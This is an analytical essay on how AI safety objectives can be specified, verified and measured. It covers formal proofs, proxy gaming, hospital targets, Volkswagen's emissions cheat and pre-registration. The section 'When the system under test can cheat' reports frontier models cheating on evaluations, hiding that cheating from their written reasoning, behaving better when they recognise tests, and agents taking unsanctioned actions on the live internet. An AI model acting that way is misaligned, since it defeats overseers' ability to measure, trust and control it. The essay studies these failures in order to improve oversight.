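Stating how verifiable an objective is helps less for the broadest objectives. For "nobody uses AI in an attack that kills 1,000 people", a year without such an attack is such weak evidence that putting a figure on it would add little. People also tend to drop a figure's conditions when they repeat it, so "at most 1 in 200 from people of that skill" soon becomes "at most 1 in 200". Still, stating the degree is better than calling every imperfect objective unverifiable, which would mean giving up on the important ones, or calling them all verifiable, which would mislead the public.

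In work on ownership that followed the 1988 paper, Hart and Moore treated an owner as the person entitled to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A safety objective can likewise specify who decides when the evidence cannot settle a question, and what happens to the model in the meantime. Without such a clause, the decision falls to whoever controls the model at the time, normally the developer.

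## Objectives written as formal specifications

Testing can rarely confirm a very low failure rate, but a mathematical proof sometimes can, because it covers every case. Whoever sets the objective must first write it as a formal specification, a mathematical statement precise enough for a proof to show whether a system meets it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach for AI systems that could cause serious harm.

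### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system needs three things besides the AI itself.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and show where the modellers are unsure. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to draft the model or learn it from data, preferably with human experts auditing the result.

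The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, usually with a limit on the probability of anything worse. Dalrymple and colleagues think this limit should ideally come from collective deliberation, since it determines how much risk the public bears.

The verifier determines whether the AI satisfies the specification within the world model, and produces either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but an untrusted AI can do it, because people can inspect the few hundred lines of code needed to check the finished proof.

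The resulting guarantee is that the AI will break the specification with at most the stated probability, provided the world behaves as the model describes. The world model corresponds to the domain assumptions in Zave and Jackson's formula, and the proof gives no evidence that those assumptions are true.

The specification concerns outcomes, so the parties can agree on it before anyone designs the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues accept any system that passes the verifier, even a neural network that no one can interpret. But the setter can limit only quantities that the world model contains, so the parties need at least an outline of the world model before they agree on the specification.

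Requiring a proof also favours some designs over others. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed adapting powerful models into networks that are easier to verify. It was the original plan for a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. A design that no verifier can handle may still be safe, but its developer can't show that it meets the objective.

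### A specification for an electricity controller

Britain's electricity grid runs at about 50 hertz, or cycles per second. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. The legal limits are 1% either side of 50. Suppose an AI controls a fleet of batteries, and a regulator wants the frequency to stay within those limits all day with a probability of at least 99.99%. In symbols, for every model *M* in a set of credible models,

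P_M(49.5 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.5 for all t from 0 to 24 hours) ≥ 0.9999

Here *f*(*t*) is the frequency at time *t*, and P_M is the probability according to model *M*. The formula means that, whichever credible model is right, the frequency leaves the band on at most one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Confirming this by observation would take about 82 years without a breach.

A proof could start from physics. When supply and demand are out of balance, the frequency changes at a rate of

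df/dt = 50 × ΔP / 2E

where ΔP is supply minus demand in gigawatts, and *E* is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machinery, in gigawatt-seconds. Suppose *E* is 200 and a power station supplying 1 gigawatt fails. The frequency then falls by 0.125 hertz per second. If the batteries replace the missing gigawatt after two seconds, the frequency stops falling at 49.75, safely within the band. Had it started at 49.7, the same failure would have taken it to 49.45. The verifier therefore also has to show that the controller normally keeps the frequency above 49.75.

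The proof still depends on the assumption that the grid hardly ever loses more than 1 gigawatt at once. On 9 August 2019, Britain's operator had enough reserve to cover a loss of about that size. After a lightning strike, a wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators stopped supplying the grid at almost the same time, a total loss of nearly 1.9 gigawatts. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic equipment disconnected about a million customers. If these failures had been modelled as independent, a logically flawless proof could have concluded that such a loss would almost never happen.

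The specification also omits much of what people want from a grid. A controller could satisfy it by cutting off customers whenever supply ran short, or by keeping many gas plants running as a precaution. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* reports that balancing already costs Britain's operator over £3 billion a year, and that grid staff err on the side of caution because they can't tell exactly how close they are to a blackout. A one-second dip to 49.49 hertz also counts as a failure, just as a national collapse does. The regulator could add a clause for each of these problems, but not for problems that nobody has thought of.

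### Whether the world model can be good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a controller provably meets its specification for *n* steps, the chance that it does so in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the formula guarantees a success rate of only about 92%. To guarantee the regulator's 99.99%, the chance of error would have to be about 1 in 860 million per step, even if the proof left no other risk. The real success rate could be better, since many errors in the model would be harmless, but nobody could rely on that without knowing which errors those are.

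In his 2024 essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", Andrew Dickson argues that people should not expect strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Proofs are about mathematical models, he writes, and the models that matter most would need more detail and more measurements of the state of the world than anyone can supply. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without data about human cells.

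General-purpose assistants are harder still, because proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a model of what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable, and say that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

They propose a conservative approach in which the world model lists a range of things that people might do, without saying how likely each one is, and the proof has to work for all of them. This avoids false precision, but too wide a range makes the specification impossible to meet. For example, no affordable set of batteries would be enough if every customer might switch on every appliance at once. Similarly, if a chatbot's user might do anything at all with an answer, the chatbot could meet the specification only by never answering.

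They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model. This helps less than it seems to, because an AI planning a theft needs to predict the results of one plan, while a proof of safety has to cover every way the AI could cause harm.

Their better reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. In the grid example, a regulator could have asked why the model treated failures as independent. But facts that nobody thought to write down, such as water on a runway, affect a trial on a real system but not a proof. So even a very good proof is at most a reason to test less.

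Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a mixture of methods, including a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model while the AI is running and switches to a simpler backup controller if the two don't match. The backup is essential for a grid because an operator can't just turn the grid off. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period. The regulator's specification covers 24 hours, so the engineers could update the model each night and would need a proof only for the following day.

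### Formulas for harm

The grid specification doesn't need the word "harm", but one for a general assistant may. In 2022, two groups proposed definitions of harm based on causal models, which are sets of equations that describe what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, in "Counterfactual Harm", compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. In simplified form,

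harm = expected value of max(0, U_default − U_actual)

U_actual is how well things went for the person, and U_default is how well they would have gone under the default. The maximum prevents benefits to some people from cancelling out harm to others.

They illustrate the point with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. The first treatment kills no one. A specification that limited only the death rate could not distinguish between the two treatments.

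"A Causal Analysis of Harm", by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, says that an action harms a person if it causes an outcome worse than both an alternative outcome and a default level of well-being. Suppose a poisoner kills someone whom a gunman would otherwise have shot a minute later. A simple comparison finds no harm, because the victim is no worse off than without the poison. Under the definition of causation the paper uses, however, the poisoner still caused the death. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Halpern also co-wrote, cites this work as one possible basis for a specification.

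An emergency on the grid is a hard case for both definitions. Suppose the controller cuts power to one district to prevent a national collapse, and a resident who depends on an electric breathing machine dies, but would also have died in the collapse. The formula of Richens et al. gives zero harm if the default is to do nothing, but very serious harm if the default is to cut off a factory instead. Under the other definition, the cut caused the death, and whether it counts as harm depends on whether the default includes a working power supply.

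Each formula gives an exact answer only after someone has chosen the baseline, and most of the moral disagreement is about that choice. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. In the emergency, the controller would meet that limit if it cut off the resident, even if a careful operator would have cut off the factory instead.

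Defenders of formal specifications can avoid a general definition of harm by choosing narrower objectives. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only within a set area. The first would contribute to the objective about novices and biological weapons, and a government could agree on the list of pathogens before anyone designed the machine. The guarantee would not cover a pathogen missing from the list, but a regulator can add a sequence to the list much more easily than it can define harm.

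### Correct proofs of the wrong specification

Suppose a programmer asks for software that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a verifier will prove it correct. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Experts make such mistakes in serious projects. In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the code that connected the verified parts to the rest of the computer. The study found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, so an overseer would still have to check the parts that the proofs didn't cover.

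AI systems can now write both programs and formal specifications. VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks, measured the two skills separately. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks on its first attempt, but specifications that were neither too weak nor too strong for only 51.0%. It completed 3.6% of the proofs. If a better prover had proved a program correct against each of the model's specifications, about half of those proofs would have been about the wrong property.

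Models have become much stronger since, and proving is getting easier. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which general-purpose models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean. But the researchers gave the models the specifications, so the scores measure how well models meet an objective and don't show whether they could have written the right one. In a March 2026 paper, Shuvendu Lahiri calls turning people's intentions into formal statements a "grand challenge".

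Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having an AI search for cases that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. These cases would make specifications easier to review, because someone who can't read formal logic can still say whether an empty list is an acceptable answer. The search would not catch an omission that all the candidates share. If every draft of the grid specification left out the customers, comparing the drafts would not show that they all allowed the controller to cut customers off.

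### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has put £59 million into an attempt to show that such guarantees are practical. In his original plan, Dalrymple set out to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe AI could not compete economically, and that no organisation would use one. The central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within an agreed specification. He wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing the electricity grid was one candidate.

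He also hoped that rival AI developers would agree to use powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees. In his simplified model of their competition, they would have reason to do so provided that this route made the world safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, captured more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects that it funded, many of them on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. Nine teams began work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). There is some demand for the results. The University of Oxford describes an electricity project, motivated partly by ARIA's programme, that assumes grid operators won't adopt learned controllers that lack safety guarantees.

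In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million award for machine-learning research just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

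Ammann also gives a political reason. She writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attack. The earlier plan would have restricted how people use powerful AI, whereas the new one assumes that others will have it and tries to strengthen what they might attack.

Cybersecurity suits formal methods because the world model can be much smaller. A network attack consists of data arriving at a machine, and engineers can in principle describe everything the machine might do in response. An American military research programme called HACMS has already used formally verified parts to build vehicle software that withstood attacks by expert testers. The vehicles included a helicopter that could carry a crew.

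Such work has been rare because it is so labor-intensive. The call for proposals puts the effort of verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work. Even if it can, ARIA does not claim that proofs would prevent attacks that rely on deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers' software or exploiting a badly configured system.

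ARIA handles the problem of wrong specifications sensibly. In its call, it acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the description of likely attackers may omit real ones. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building a component and verifying it against a declared specification, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the red team's report and choosing their next target. A successful attack on a component with a valid proof would show which assumption or clause was wrong, and the builders could correct it before anyone relied on the software.

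By late 2026 the results were mostly preparatory. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. It also announces eight cybersecurity projects, sharing £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Galois, a software research company, is developing an ARIA-funded benchmark to find where AI reasoning about code fails. The page lists no finished system that an organisation runs with a proof of safety.

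ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change of direction, so the change isn't evidence that specifying safety in the physical world is impossible. But it does postpone the hardest test. The cybersecurity projects, due to run until November 2027, could show that AI makes proofs about software affordable, but not whether anyone can write an adequate specification for a power grid, let alone for an assistant that talks to the public.

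## When a measured target replaces the goal

Nobody can yet write a formal specification for most safety objectives, so overseers rely on proxies such as test scores. A proxy is useful as long as whatever raises the score also makes people safer. But once an overseer rewards the score, the developer has a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which may do nothing for safety.

Suppose that two things can raise a score *S*: real improvements in safety (*g*) and changes that help only on the test (*h*), so that

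S = g + h

Before anyone rewards a safety score, developers have little reason to raise it without making the model safer, so a higher score usually means a safer model. Once the score is rewarded, developers will raise it in whatever way takes the least effort. If gaining a point without improving safety takes a tenth of the effort of gaining one by improving it, most of the next increase won't reflect better safety, and an overseer who sees only the total score can't tell the difference.

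The economist Charles Goodhart drew a similar lesson from Britain's attempt in the 1980s to control inflation with targets for the money supply. As Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, he reasoned that people change their behaviour when they know that someone will use their data to control them, so a statistical pattern that existed before the target tends to break down afterwards.

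### How a reward moves effort

Honest people can weaken a proxy without meaning to. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their time between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks that it can't. For example, teachers who are paid by test results may work harder, but they may also neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

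In the model, workers put more effort into a task until the reward for a little more equals the personal cost of making it. Take an AI company's safety team, with invented figures. The team spends *a* days a month raising its score on a published test and *b* days searching for dangers that the test misses. Its personal cost is

C = ½a² + ½b² + ½ab − 6a − 6b

The squared terms make each extra day harder than the last, and the term ½*ab* makes work on one task more tiring for people who are also doing the other. The negative terms reflect that the team cares about its work and would do some of it without a reward. If the company pays a reward *r* for each day's worth of improvement in the score, and nothing for the search, the team chooses *a* and *b* so that

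a + ½b − 6 = r

b + ½a − 6 = 0

The table gives the results for three reward sizes. The figures in its last column are based on the assumption that a day of searching prevents three times as much harm as a day spent on the test.

| Reward (*r*) | Days on the test (*a*) | Days searching (*b*) | Total days | Benefit to the public (*a* + 3*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
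| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With the largest reward, the team works 50% more days and does three times as much for the score. Anyone watching only the score would see steady progress, but the public gets a quarter less benefit.

In the second equation, each extra day on the test removes half a day of searching. The reward therefore helps the public if a day of searching is worth less than two days on the test, and hurts if it is worth more. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the general rule and show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task well, if the unmeasured task matters enough.

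This conclusion holds only if the team does some searching without a reward. A company under heavy commercial pressure might do none, so dropping the reward would reduce work on the test without adding any searching. Sometimes what people learn from one task also makes the other easier, so rewarding one encourages both. Where the tasks compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing them between workers and giving stronger incentives to the one whose work is easier to measure. An AI company could reward one team for its test score and pay another a fixed salary to look for what the test misses.

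### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the English health service gave each of its trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulances, a published star rating based on about 50 targets. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Bevan and Hood report dramatic improvements. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

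Some of the reported improvement was not real. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of emergency patients being seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits had probably improved, though by less than the government claimed.

Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

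The worst harm occurred where the reported figures may have been accurate. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

The eye clinic's objective failed because it covered only first appointments, so a more careful audit of the figures would not have saved anyone's sight. The ambulance objective was reasonable, but the test relied on trusts to classify their own calls. Enforcement also failed, because trusts supplied much of the data the government used to rate them and nobody audited it systematically.

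Bevan and Hood cite studies in which between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets, and they conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine. But they don't recommend abolishing targets, because the practical alternatives also have well-known problems and the comparison with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland is hard to dismiss.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

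American rules limited Volkswagen's diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Regulators checked this in a laboratory, using driving patterns that every carmaker knew. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and ran the full emissions controls only during it.

In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was achievable.

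The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. Nearly 500,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

The test failed here, although the objective was clear and the law already prohibited this kind of software. Enforcement worked once regulators had measurements from the road, partly because the agency could refuse to approve the next year's cars. But for about six years the agency had relied on a laboratory test that a car's software could detect, and the results would have looked just as good however large the fine was.

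### Safety scores that follow capability

An AI developer can sometimes raise a safety score just by training a more capable model, without cheating or doing any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this might happen. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A match of 100% means an identical order, and 0% means no relation.

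The correlation with model capability was 82% for a benchmark of moral judgement, 81% for one on common misconceptions, and 79% for one that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 82% between the maths sections of two American college entrance exams. Three tests of social bias, however, had low correlations. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, more capable models did worse (−67%).

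A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still measure something useful, since a model that knows more facts will probably mislead fewer people. But a developer can also use it to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

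Those models are now old, and later work has complicated the result. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, requires a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. The way a safety score is calculated can therefore determine whether it correlates with capability.

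The headline formula, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A model that answers "unsafe" every time finds all the unsafe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Their developers could have raised these scores by training the models to label every record unsafe.

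Safety benchmarks also rank models differently. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B did best at not completing harmful tasks, but it correctly labelled only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records, the lowest share of any model. Its good result may partly reflect limited ability, because the harmful-task score depends on how much of a task a model completes, so a model that attempts a harmful task and fails still gets credit for safety.

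In some cases, models with higher scores may be more dangerous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, cites preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only risks that people have already identified. It also criticizes the 79% that rely on simple pass-or-fail rates, which are a poor guide to harm in use. For example, it reports that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused about 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of requests for sexual content, so it was about seven times as likely to answer a request for sexual content. Those requests were also more than 100 times as common in a large sample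 of real conversations. Multiplying the two factors suggests that the model would answer about 800 times as many requests for sexual content as requests about self-harm, though this doesn't account for how serious each answer would be.

### When the system under test can cheat

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to defeat emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to defeat a test without anyone intending it, because training that rewards success can also reward shortcuts.

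The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and does not assume that the model meant to deceive anyone. All five models cheated or tried to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

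| Model | Share of test runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used may have missed some attempts. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model. This is mildly encouraging, since developers can change their training.

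Undetected cheating could badly distort a result. If a model honestly solved half its tasks and passed another 14.1% by cheating when it would otherwise have failed them, its score would be 64%. AISI guards against this by having people review the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes, which slows the work. Asking the models is not a reliable substitute. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, its written reasoning showed no sign of the cheating.

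#### One model, three results

In June 2026 the testing organisation METR could not get a usable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

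Suppose a safety policy requires stricter safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes |

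The model and the test runs are the same in every row, so a policy that specified the 40 hours but not the scoring rule would let whoever chose the rule decide the verdict. The confidence intervals add to the difficulty, because the usual method barely excludes a value above 40 hours, and discarding the attempts gives a range that extends far below and far above 40.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much work a model will do properly. But if a safety threshold uses the same rule, a model that cheats more gets a lower capability estimate and is less likely to trigger stricter safeguards. That estimate may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, and skilful cheating can itself be a dangerous ability. An overseer who wants to rule out danger should therefore use the scoring rule that gives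 the highest estimate, and accept that some harmless models will trigger the safeguards.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used other test results shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement was reasonable, but it could not have established whether a developer bound by the 40-hour criterion had complied.

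#### Models that recognise tests

A model can also distort a result by behaving better when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. A model can recognise a test without remarking on it, so 13% is a minimum for how often it did. Newer models have since replaced both, and METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

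Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%. An overseer who permits 0.5% would approve the model, which would then break the rule in use four times as often as permitted. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 2%.

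METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct. It would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The detected rate of cheating is thus also a proxy. A developer that trains a model until its monitor detects no cheating may end up with an honest model or one that hides its cheating better, and the monitor can't distinguish them. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' written reasoning, because such training would give the models a reason to conceal their intentions there.

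### Remedies and their cost to engineers

Using several measures makes it harder to raise the score without improving safety, but adding more is not enough. The English star ratings combined about 50, and a hospital with the top rating could still contain a scandalously poor clinical service. Averages hide such failures. Requiring a pass on every measure avoids this, but a safe model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all. Having many measures also makes it less clear to engineers what to work on first. Two measures that penalise opposite errors are often better than ten that overlap. For example, engineers can easily understand the targets of finding unsafe records and recognising harmless ones, and a model that answers "unsafe" every time would get full marks on the first but none on the second.

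Undisclosed tests keep developers from preparing for particular questions. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests for hidden software but declined to describe them. Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the procedure in advance and the details afterwards, much as drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

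Keeping a test secret makes engineers' work considerably harder, because they can't rehearse the test or reproduce a failure until the overseer releases the details, and then the overseer needs a new test. Less predictable conditions also produce noisier results. When European regulators began testing cars on the road in 2017, they at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI overseer can reduce these problems by publishing the objective, the kind of attacker and the passing value, and keeping only the individual questions secret. But secrecy does little against a model that recognises tests in general.

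Random inspection of real use deals with that problem better, because the model is not in a test. If 1 conversation in 10,000 breaks a rule, an inspector who reads 30,000 random conversations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. An automated monitor could do most of the reading, as far as users' privacy allows. Engineers lose little clarity, since the rule stays the same and only the timing is unknown. Site visits are vaguer, because inspectors follow up whatever looks wrong, but Bevan and Hood point out that staff often give visiting inspectors useful tips. The main weakness of random inspection is that it can't start until the model is in use, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

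Incident data can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation in July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the investigation's finding that 122 test runs included 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. None of the actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

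An overseer should be careful about rewarding low incident counts. If one company has 100 incidents and detects 5% of them, it reports 5. If another has 60 and detects 90%, it reports 54. A penalty for each reported incident would fall mostly on the safer company and encourage both to look less hard for incidents. Overseers would do better to penalise concealment. Engineers can learn precisely what went wrong from incident reports, but not what standard to meet next time.

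An audit of the goal itself checks whether the proxy still tracks the result people want. The patient surveys did this for English hospitals, and the road measurements did it for diesel cars. For the objective about novices and biological weapons, a developer could periodically run a controlled trial on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. Some novices would use the model and others wouldn't, and the developer would compare the results with the model's test scores. If the scores improve and the gap between the groups doesn't shrink, the test no longer measures what it was meant to.

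Such trials are slow and expensive, so they can't replace routine tests. They also unsettle engineers more than any other remedy, because a team that has met its target may learn that the target was wrong. A developer will accept that more readily if the parties have agreed beforehand on who may change the target and when. An audit of the goal can also find a problem before the harm is done. At the eye clinic, incident forms revealed the damage only after patients had lost their sight. Checking whether all eye patients, not just new ones, were getting their appointments on time might have revealed the cancelled follow-ups sooner.

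## Fixing objectives in advance and revising them later

If an audit shows that a target was wrong, somebody has to change it, and a developer that changes its own target may have good reasons or bad ones. The usual protection is to fix the objective and its acceptance criterion before anyone knows the results. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Whoever chooses a criterion late already knows roughly which criteria the model would pass.
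- That party has a stake in the verdict.
- People with this knowledge and this stake tend to choose criteria close to what they have already achieved.
- Someone can state a good enough criterion early.

A developer that chooses its safety criterion after seeing test results can end up approving an inadequate safeguard without cheating. Suppose there are five defensible tests of a safeguard, and an inadequate safeguard has a 30% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. If the developer picks one test beforehand, the inadequate safeguard has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer sees all five results before deciding which test is most relevant, it has an 83% chance of having at least one pass to choose from. It can give a sincere reason for its choice, because every test was defensible. Registering each test run with an overseer wouldn't prevent this, since the developer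 could publish all five results and still choose among them.

### What happened when scientists registered their hypotheses

Scientists face a similar temptation. A study usually measures many things, journals prefer positive findings, and researchers can wait until they see the data to decide which comparison was the important one. Many researchers now register their hypotheses before they collect data, so others can compare their results with those of unregistered studies.

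In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, drawn at random from papers that claimed to test a hypothesis. For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the study begins and promises to publish whatever the result. Researchers found support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

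Better hypotheses can't easily explain the 96%. If every hypothesis were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, only 90% of the results would be positive, and most psychology studies have much less than a 90% chance. Some selection must have taken place, but the comparison doesn't separate researchers who changed their hypotheses from researchers who never published their failures. More of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which researchers tend to do when they doubt the original result. But only about half of the registered reports that tested new ideas found support for them.

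Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The later investigators had all registered their main outcome in a public database beforehand, and none of the earlier ones had. Trials this large seldom go unpublished, so unpublished failures probably explain less of the difference than they do in psychology.

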